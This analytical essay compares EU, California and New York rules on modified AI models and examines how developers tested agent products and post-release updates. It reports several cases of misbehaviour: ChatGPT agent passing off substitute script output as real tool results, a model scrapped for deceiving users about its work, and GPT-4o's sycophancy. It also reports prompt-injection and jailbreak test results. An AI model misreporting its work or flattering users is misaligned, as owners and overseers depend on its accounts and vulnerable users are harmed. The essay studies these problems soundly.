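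Cohere sells models that other companies build into their own products. Its Chief Scientist decides whether Cohere's products are ready for customers, who may run further tests before they launch a system built on them. Customers can more easily test their own tools and permissions, which Cohere may know little about, but they are less likely to have the expertise to test for severe risks or access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Cohere offers to support customers who have additional requirements, but lets them decide whether a new product needs more testing.

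## Legal clauses on modified models

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a developer may have to finish a full risk assessment before giving an existing model a new tool. California requires developers to publish a report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and New York soon will too. Neither state's law defines "substantially modified". To compare the three texts, suppose a company assesses a model as a chatbot in January, then gives it a web browser in July without changing its weights.

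### When a Model Report needs an update

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including biological attacks, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's rules on safety and security.

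A developer that signs the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer justifies accepting the model's risks and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

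- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more computing time.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
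- New developments, such as much better tests, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

OpenAI's framework uses the same general test, but its own examples mention neither tools nor computing time.

Under the Code's glossary, a model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". The model the company is about to release with a browser is therefore a new version of an assessed model, even if the company objects that the Code covers models and not systems, and that a browser is part of the system.

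The company can still argue that the change isn't material, since the Code doesn't define "material" either. This argument is stronger if the January tests already included a browser, as the Code requires when the company is planning or considering a product with one. It is weak if the company accepted the risk because the model couldn't look anything up.

### Before the change goes live

When a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the developer must finish the new report and the full assessment behind it before making the change available. For other triggers, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

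A full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For the browser, the company could probably keep its results on what the model knows about pathogens and concentrate on hacking and prompt injection.

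Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and independent outside testers normally have to take part. A company that wants to launch next week therefore has a strong incentive to decide that its new tool is not a material change.

The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, between full assessments, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. They can define these points by time, training computation, number of users, computing time per task or affordances. If the company has made every new affordance a trigger point, it must run a quick check on the browser before it can know whether the full assessment is necessary. Under OpenAI's framework, such checks are optional.

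Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This again involves a full assessment, apart from the parts that are still appropriate. A developer can skip the six-monthly update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
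- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

These exceptions don't apply to the main trigger, so a developer can't use them to avoid an update after a material change. The browser also rules out the first exception, because it changes the model's affordances. OpenAI's version of this exception is looser, since it depends only on whether capabilities have materially changed.

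### The conditions for "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can get some relief by comparing a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
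3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the two models separately for each risk. The newer model qualifies if it meets three further conditions:

1. After identifying the newer model's risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The newer model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
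3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty and explain in the Model Report how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

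Under the relief, the developer doesn't need outside testers for that risk and doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. It still has to do its own full assessment before first releasing a model or making a material change.

The benchmark condition isn't enough because it can miss a change like the browser. If the company runs its benchmarks without the browser, the scores will be the same as in January because the weights are the same. The last condition is harder to meet, since the browser is a known difference in affordances. The company could perhaps argue that web access adds little to the risk of manipulation, but that would be much harder to argue for the risk of cyberattacks.

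Another weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a reference model without having had the kind of assessment the Code now requires. The baseline can also rise with each release, as under Anthropic's off-cycle rule, because a model that qualifies for the relief can become a reference model once it has passed its own full assessment.

### When a customer becomes the provider

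Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

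Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is then

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25

A customer that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the AI Act's 10^25 presumption threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

| Customer's modification | Training computation | Share of original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
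|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a browser | 0 | 0% | No | No |
| Fine-tunes the model | 3 × 10^23 | 1% | No | No |
| Trains it much further | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | No | Yes |
| Trains it further still | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the customer's obligations depend on whether the original developer has told it how much computation it used. Estimates also only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a customer near the threshold can't be sure whether it has crossed it. A customer that does become the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in "exceptional circumstances".

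The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks. This is a good reason to make the customer responsible above the threshold, but smaller modifications may also be hard to predict, since even a short round of training can add a lot of ability. The Commission calls its threshold only indicative and expects to judge cases individually, so a smaller modification might still make the customer responsible.

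A customer who adds the browser does no training, so it almost certainly doesn't become the model's provider. But the original developer may have to update its Model Report. The Code counts use by others as use of the model, so a customer's agent could materially change how the model is used if it became popular. The developer would have a reasonable time to complete the update, since it didn't make the change itself.

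The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick notes in its comparison of the draft and final guidelines (Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025)). The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's life. A developer could therefore release many improved versions over several years without any of them legally counting as a new model. The Code's requirement for a full assessment before a model first goes on the market would apply only once, and later versions would depend on Measure 7.6, which makes the meaning of "materially" even more important.

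The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 30 summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, covers the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. None of the amendments the summary lists changes the update clauses or the one-third test.

### California's "substantially modified version"

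California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report.

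The law's definitions don't include "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report, and must comply with that framework. A developer could set a fairly strict rule by counting code execution and agent scaffolds as substantial modifications, much as Meta does in its list of significant changes. It could also set a vague rule, which would make a breach hard to prove.

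Whether the browser counts is therefore mostly up to the company. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the model's tools, but other passages suggest a narrower meaning. The law's examples of modifications are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change the weights, and its definition of deployment treats "other software" as separate from the model it is combined with. The company probably doesn't owe a report unless its own framework counts new tools.

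Further training can bring a model within the law even if no single round is very large. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses the threshold, and the model presumably counts as a new frontier model. Giving the model a browser does not add to this total.

Even when a report is due, SB 53 doesn't directly require new tests. The developer summarises the assessments it did under its own framework, so if that framework allows carried-over results, a new report could describe old tests. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection against abuse. If the company claimed that its chatbot tests proved the browsing version safe, it might break this rule whether or not adding the browser was a substantial modification. Statements made reasonably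 and in good faith are exempt.

Regulators have little power to settle what "substantially modified" means. Earlier drafts would have let California's attorney general make rules on the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, but it doesn't have to consider the meaning of "substantially modified".

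### New York's equivalent

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's clause on modified models is almost identical to California's. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. It does not define the phrase and leaves large developers to set their own test.

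New York's Act differs slightly. It requires developers to describe their test "in detail", which might make a one-line answer harder to defend. The Act also has a section on rulemaking authority, so the state may be able to clarify the phrase by regulation. An early State Senate bill defined "knowledge distillation", but the final definitions omit the term.

As in California, a developer that adds the browser probably owes a report only if its own framework treats new tools as substantial modifications. A customer that adds the browser owes nothing. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York also has no equivalent of the EU rule that can require the original developer to update its report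 because of a customer's new product.

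## Agent products built on an assessed model

OpenAI has tested its main agent products to different extents. For Operator, it retested two kinds of severe risk and carried over two ratings from the underlying model. For Deep Research and ChatGPT agent, it ran tests in every area its framework then covered. For dots, it relied on GPT-6 Astra's capability ratings in biology and cybersecurity, and tested only the safeguards and the agent's behaviour.

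| Product | Model underneath | What OpenAI added | Severe-risk ratings | Launch and system card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | GPT-4o | Training to use a screen, cursor and keyboard | Medium in persuasion, Low in three other areas | Both on January 23, 2025 |
| Deep Research | Early version of o3 | Training for web research, a browser, a tool for running code | Medium in all four areas | Launch on February 2, 2025, card on February 25 |
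| ChatGPT agent | New model in the o3 family | The abilities of Operator and Deep Research, a terminal, connections to apps | High in biology and chemistry, below High in cybersecurity | Both on July 17, 2025 |
| Dots | GPT-6 Astra | A cloud computer for each dot, connections to users' accounts, constant operation | High in biology, Critical in cybersecurity | Launch on September 29, 2026, tests in an appendix to Astra's card |

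Of the four products, only dots added new tools to an existing model without new training. The training involved in the other three makes it harder to tell what the tools contributed.

### Operator

Operator could order groceries or book a table in a web browser by looking at the screen and moving a cursor, as a person would. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), Operator's model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

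When OpenAI assessed Operator, an agent built on GPT-4o, it rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if each rating was Medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI reasoned in its *Operator System Card* (2025) that visual browsing was the only new frontier capability and could plausibly affect two of its tests. These measured whether an agent could use online biology tools and suppliers, and whether it could acquire resources such as money and computing power. OpenAI adapted both tests to Operator and kept GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion (Medium) and cybersecurity (Low).

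Operator succeeded at only 1% of the biology tasks. In one, it found the right web page for a virus genome in all ten attempts but never copied the first 60 letters correctly, because it misread or miscounted them. In the autonomy test, it rented a cloud computer with an AI chip in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed prompts, but failed the other two main tasks every time. OpenAI believed a dangerously autonomous model would need to do well on all three, so it rated Operator as Low.

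Operator did much worse than GPT-4o on some of the simpler subtasks. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI blamed the visual interface, which led Operator to misread long strings of characters and make mistakes when editing code. Both Low ratings therefore depended partly on Operator's trouble handling text through that interface. A developer that later gave the same model a terminal could not safely reuse those ratings, even though it had tested the model as an agent.

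The inherited cybersecurity rating was probably right, given how badly Operator handled code. But OpenAI's argument for skipping the test was incomplete. OpenAI considered the effect of browsing but said little about the new training, which had taught the model to reason and correct its errors, both of which are useful for hacking.

### Tests of product safety

Most of the Operator card concerns product safety, meaning whether the agent causes harm in ordinary use rather than whether it helps someone cause a catastrophe. OpenAI grouped the dangers by source: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile instructions on websites.

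OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask the user before actions like sending an email or paying, and estimated that this reduced the risk by about 90%.

OpenAI also tried 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without any protection, 62% succeeded, compared with 23% against the final model. A separate monitor, which pauses Operator when it detects a suspicious screen, caught 99% of another set of 77 attacks. After testers discovered new attacks during one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. Safeguards that can change this quickly need frequent retesting, because an old result may understate or overstate how well they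 work.

A product with few dangerous capabilities can still make harmful mistakes. Operator had little skill at hacking and almost none in biology, but it could still send a private email to the wrong person. GPT-4o's assessment as a chatbot could not have measured how often this would happen.

In March 2025, OpenAI offered Operator's model to selected outside developers, who could use it beyond the browser and rewrite its system messages. OpenAI had testers look for the additional risks, and they examined jailbreaks, harmful mistakes and missed requests for confirmation. The section OpenAI added to the system card contains no further tests for severe risks. This partial check of the safeguards was reasonable for a change in deployment, except that developers could now combine the model with tools that avoided its problems with reading text on a screen.

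### Deep Research

Deep Research spends several minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on February 2, 2025 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*, 2025), and published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 23 days later. Willison (2025) noted in *Deep research System Card* that the card appeared the day the product reached subscribers to the $20 Plus plan.

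OpenAI had tested for severe risks before the launch and kept testing in the following weeks. During that time, outsiders had no results to examine and no card for the underlying model, o3, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Mowshowitz, in *We’re in Deep Research*, considered the lack of a card for Deep Research strongly against the spirit of the Seoul commitments. He also argued that OpenAI should use Deep Research when it tests new models for severe risks, and should already have done so with o3-mini, released two days earlier. An agent product can thus make an earlier assessment of a different model look incomplete.

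OpenAI rated Deep Research as Medium risk in all four areas it assessed. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. It could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and OpenAI believed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would raise the biology rating to High.

Deep Research wrote impressive arguments, but OpenAI rated it Medium for persuasion, partly because it considered the product too slow, too expensive and too tightly rationed for mass persuasion. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could run ten queries a month, and Pro subscribers could run 120. A much faster and cheaper version would undermine this reasoning even if its arguments were no better.

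### When the model can look up the answers

OpenAI ran many of the tests with and without browsing. Browsing seemed to make a large difference in hacking challenges. In these challenges, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

| Difficulty | Solved without browsing | Solved with browsing |
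|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% |
| College | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% |

However, the challenges were public, and people had posted solutions online. In many attempts, the model found crucial steps or even the hidden text. OpenAI calls this contamination. Developers usually prevent it by keeping test questions out of the training data, but that doesn't help when the model can search the web during the test.

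OpenAI therefore removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions. This left some challenges with fewer than 12 valid attempts, so OpenAI compared success rates for single attempts.

| Difficulty | All attempts with browsing | After removing contaminated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The corrected rates were within the margin of error of the rates without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking ability and that the higher scores came mainly from looking up answers.

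This is the right correction for measuring how well a model could attack a system whose flaws nobody has described. It may understate the danger to systems with known flaws, because a real attacker can also read published instructions. A developer assessing a browsing agent should report the figures with and without the correction and explain which threat each represents.

In biology, browsing helped a little even without contamination. It added 4 percentage points on an unpublished test of practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI also found that it improved performance on 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments. The model had found useful information on the web, but not the answers. Browsing made little difference on software engineering and machine learning tests, so OpenAI could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about other areas if it had measured the effect in only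 one.

Deep Research also needed new tests for prompt injection. Before OpenAI added protections, attacks succeeded in up to 4% of text-based attempts and up to 18.5% of those that included images. Afterwards, the highest rates were 0.5% and 2.6%. OpenAI also stopped the model from constructing its own web addresses, which an attacker could have used to extract a password or other private data. That protection is part of the system, so a new product with the same weights might not have it.

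### ChatGPT agent's High rating

ChatGPT agent combined Deep Research's ability to gather information with Operator's visual browser. It also had a terminal and could connect to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry because earlier models had been close to that threshold. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model across it. Comparing a new version only with the previous one can miss this cumulative change.

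A version trained not to refuse and given browsing scored no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It got the highest score so far on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still did worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.

Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found clearer gains on tasks that required searching many sources. They selected ten very difficult biology questions that depended on finding information in particular publications. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. On a virology test that depended less on searching, the agent failed the same 15 hard questions that o3 usually failed.

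The agent also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly in another SecureBio test. It did less well with a specialised protein-design tool. When it couldn't install or run the tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. Seven outside experts similarly found that it answered knowledge questions at close to a specialist's level but did worse on practical agent tasks, perhaps because of technical glitches.

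The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it, and the agent began answering after a single short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches and calculations. It scored lower than o3 on two biology tests. These results come from a system that customers may never have used, so a later assessment shouldn't rely on them as a baseline.

OpenAI's decision was a precaution, and outside observers mostly accepted it. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* agreed that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

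### How much came from the tools

To separate the effects of the new training and the tools properly, OpenAI would have had to test both o3 and the new model with each set of tools. It made only some of these comparisons, which suggest that the main gain was in finding and combining information and that the new training added little general knowledge or hacking skill.

ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 and o4-mini on hacking challenges without browsing. None of the three could complete a simulated attack on a small retailer's network, even with hints. The agent also showed no improvement on tests related to automating AI research. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, o3 with browsing scored 95.4% and ChatGPT agent 91.4%, so the agent's other tools and extra training didn't make it more accurate on that test. OpenAI found that flaws in its own answer key caused some of the apparent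 errors.

SecureBio's results match this pattern. The agent performed about as well as o3 where searching many sources helped little, and better where it helped a lot. But we cannot tell how much of this gain came from having the tools and how much from learning to use them well. Deep Research and ChatGPT agent were both specially trained to use their tools, so an ordinary version of o3 with the same browser might gain less.

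OpenAI's comparisons also show why old scores are an unreliable baseline. OpenAI had replaced many of the hacking challenges since o3's release, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so it reran o3 and o4-mini to make the comparison fair. On the laboratory protocol questions, it had earlier reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert, but the score fell after it removed more contamination. A company that compared ChatGPT agent with the published scores might have wrongly concluded that the model was less capable, because the tests had become harder or less contaminated.

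### ChatGPT agent's safeguards

The High rating led OpenAI to add safeguards that Operator and Deep Research hadn't needed. A fast classifier flags content related to biology, and a reasoning model then classifies it as dangerous or not. They check the user's messages, the agent's tool use and its final answer. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related content in a sample that resembled normal traffic. The reasoning model caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set.

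The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them before launch. OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with safeguards, would help people without a background in biology answer questions about making two biological weapons. Average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so the results don't rule out a smaller one. They also don't contradict the model's High rating, because that rating covers what the model could do without safeguards.

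OpenAI compared the agent's product safety with that of two versions of Operator, the original and one built on o3 that it had introduced in May (OpenAI, 2025). Higher scores are better.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Protecting private data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
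| Resisting instructions to fetch private data and leak it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |

The agent was better than Operator on o3 at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse on the other three tests. OpenAI couldn't have learned this from Operator's card, even though the two products shared a browser. These scores measure only the model, but OpenAI also used monitors, limited what the terminal could send and receive, and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers couldn't extract information from it. It said it might later reconsider the restrictions on memory and the terminal. Lifting either one would be a good reason to repeat the tests for data theft.

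### Anthropic's and Google's agents

Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company checked whether computer use increased the severe risks covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the model should stay at AI Safety Level 2. Anthropic argued that computer use mainly made it easier for a model to apply skills it already had, so the immediate concerns were misuse and prompt injection.

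Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, in August 2025 and published product safety results for it. Prompt injections succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new protections and in 11.2% with them. Cowork, which followed in January 2026, lets Claude work on files on a user's computer. A prompt injection there can put the user's documents at risk as well as their web accounts, so the Chrome results wouldn't be enough to assess Cowork's safety. Neither product would require an off-cycle analysis under Anthropic's current policy if it used an already analysed model.

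In October 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a specialised model built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google identified the main new risks as misuse by users, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injections and scams on websites, which closely matches OpenAI's list for Operator. Because Google had trained a new version, its present framework would call for at least the smaller check that follows post-training. Gemini Deep Research, a research agent, is a harder case because the framework's rule for later versions doesn't clearly apply if Google gives the agent access to more sources or more time to work but doesn't retrain the model.

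### Dots and Muse

The newest agents have much wider access to people's lives. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how the journalist Casey Newton tried one of OpenAI's dots. The agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. To help with an insurance form, it found his lease, looked up city websites and checked budget documents. An attacker who took control of such an agent could read the same documents and write to the same people.

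Besides testing Astra in the dots harness, OpenAI added protections to the product. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published on launch day, describes a protected workspace for each dot, rules that users can set themselves and a separate check before a dot acts. These protections are not part of Astra, so Astra's original tests could not show how well they work.

The carried-over cybersecurity rating is easy to defend, because OpenAI had based it on what Astra could do when well equipped. The biology rating is harder to judge. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumed that someone would need weeks or months of persistent help to cause severe biological harm. An agent that works continuously could make such help easier to get.

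The choice of model also mattered for reasons that the capability ratings don't cover. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Executives stressed that dots would use the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Such deception is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent's owner can't watch every step and depends on its account of the work.

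Meta may presume that Muse, its consumer agent, has the same risk threshold as the model it is built on, unless Meta considers the agent's tools and scaffold a material change.

That presumption could be sound for biological knowledge, which doesn't change when a model gains access to a shopping account, but it is less useful for safeguards. For an agent built on a model like Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released on the basis of its safeguards, Meta would have to show that those safeguards still work when instructions arrive through emails and shop pages. It would also need product-safety tests of payments and confirmations. These tests are especially important because Meta takes a share of each transaction, so it earns more when the agent completes a purchase than when it stops to ask.

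### Whether the model's assessment covers the product

The case for relying on the model's assessment is that a product can't bring out abilities the model doesn't have, so a thorough first test of the model should cover the product too. Another full assessment could also take experts away from testing new models. Some results support this view. Operator kept GPT-4o's Low ratings after OpenAI retested it for biology and autonomy. Browsing didn't clearly improve Deep Research's hacking once OpenAI removed the copied answers, and ChatGPT agent was no better at hacking than o3.

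These results are weaker support than they seem, because OpenAI learned them only after testing the products. Before testing, OpenAI could reasonably have expected a browser and a terminal to help with hacking. Operator's low scores also came partly from its poor handling of text on a screen, so they didn't reliably show what its model could do with other tools.

The opposing view is that new affordances need their own assessment, because they change what a model can achieve and how people can attack it. ChatGPT agent is the best example of a change in capabilities. SecureBio judged that the agent's ability to retrieve and analyse many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. A test limited to what o3 could recall would have missed these capabilities. However, ChatGPT agent was also a newly trained model, so OpenAI would have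 had good reason to test it even under a rule that ignored tools.

Dots are a better test of the opposing view because the model stayed the same. The safeguards blocked hacking about as well as before, which supports relying on Astra's assessment. But the rise in oversteps over longer chains of tasks is a good reason to assess the product's behaviour separately. That doesn't mean OpenAI had to repeat every test of Astra's knowledge.

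It is therefore better to treat capabilities and safeguards differently. A developer can carry over a capability rating if the original testers gave the model tools at least as good as the product's and at least as much working time, and if the rating didn't depend on a limitation that the product removes. Astra's cybersecurity rating nearly meets this standard, but Operator's ratings would not have met it for a version with a terminal. Each new agent's safeguards and behaviour need new tests in its own environment, since ChatGPT agent, though built partly from Operator, was worse at protecting private data than the o3 version of Operator.

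## Updates and model swaps after release

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so the name "GPT-4o" came to refer to several sets of weights. A system card covers only the weights the developer tested. A customer or auditor therefore has to know which version is running before they can tell whether the card's results still apply.

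### Dated versions and moving aliases

Companies that build on a model usually have their software send it requests through an API. Each request names the model by either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, that should stay the same until the developer retires it. An alias is a name that the developer can point at a new version at any time, so a program that uses one may get a different model without any change to its own code.

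OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes the alias chat-latest as pointing to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias to a new snapshot on June 24, 2026, and again on October 7. By then, OpenAI described the alias as pointing to the latest model for ChatGPT's paying customers, so the rule for choosing the model also seems to have changed.

Some models have only an alias. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* recommends snapshots to keep behaviour consistent, but lists only gpt-5-chat-latest. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated version of this model so that researchers could reproduce their results.

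In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what outsiders can find out about nine developers' models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

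Safety tests are hard to connect to the model that customers use. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", and an auditor who calls gpt-5-2025-08-07 can't tell which results, if any, apply to it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is better, though some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate an upper bound, but it means not every score describes the released model.

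No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the card. Such a check is technically possible, at least for a hosting company. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later check that the version hasn't changed.

A fixed model snapshot can still behave differently if the system around it differs. By default, for example, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

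### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when asked to by someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

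The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In one of them, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Reward signals score the model's answers during reinforcement learning so that training favours the high-scoring ones. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

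An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

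OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model then did well in automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran its usual safety tests, which mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to skew the training, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

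None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's rules for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

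By Sunday, it was clear to OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on May 2 and included several promises:

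- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to testers' impressions.
- In some cases, it would first offer a new version to volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

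The last promise addressed OpenAI's separate mistake of not announcing the update in advance, which left users to work out for themselves why ChatGPT was behaving differently. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle.

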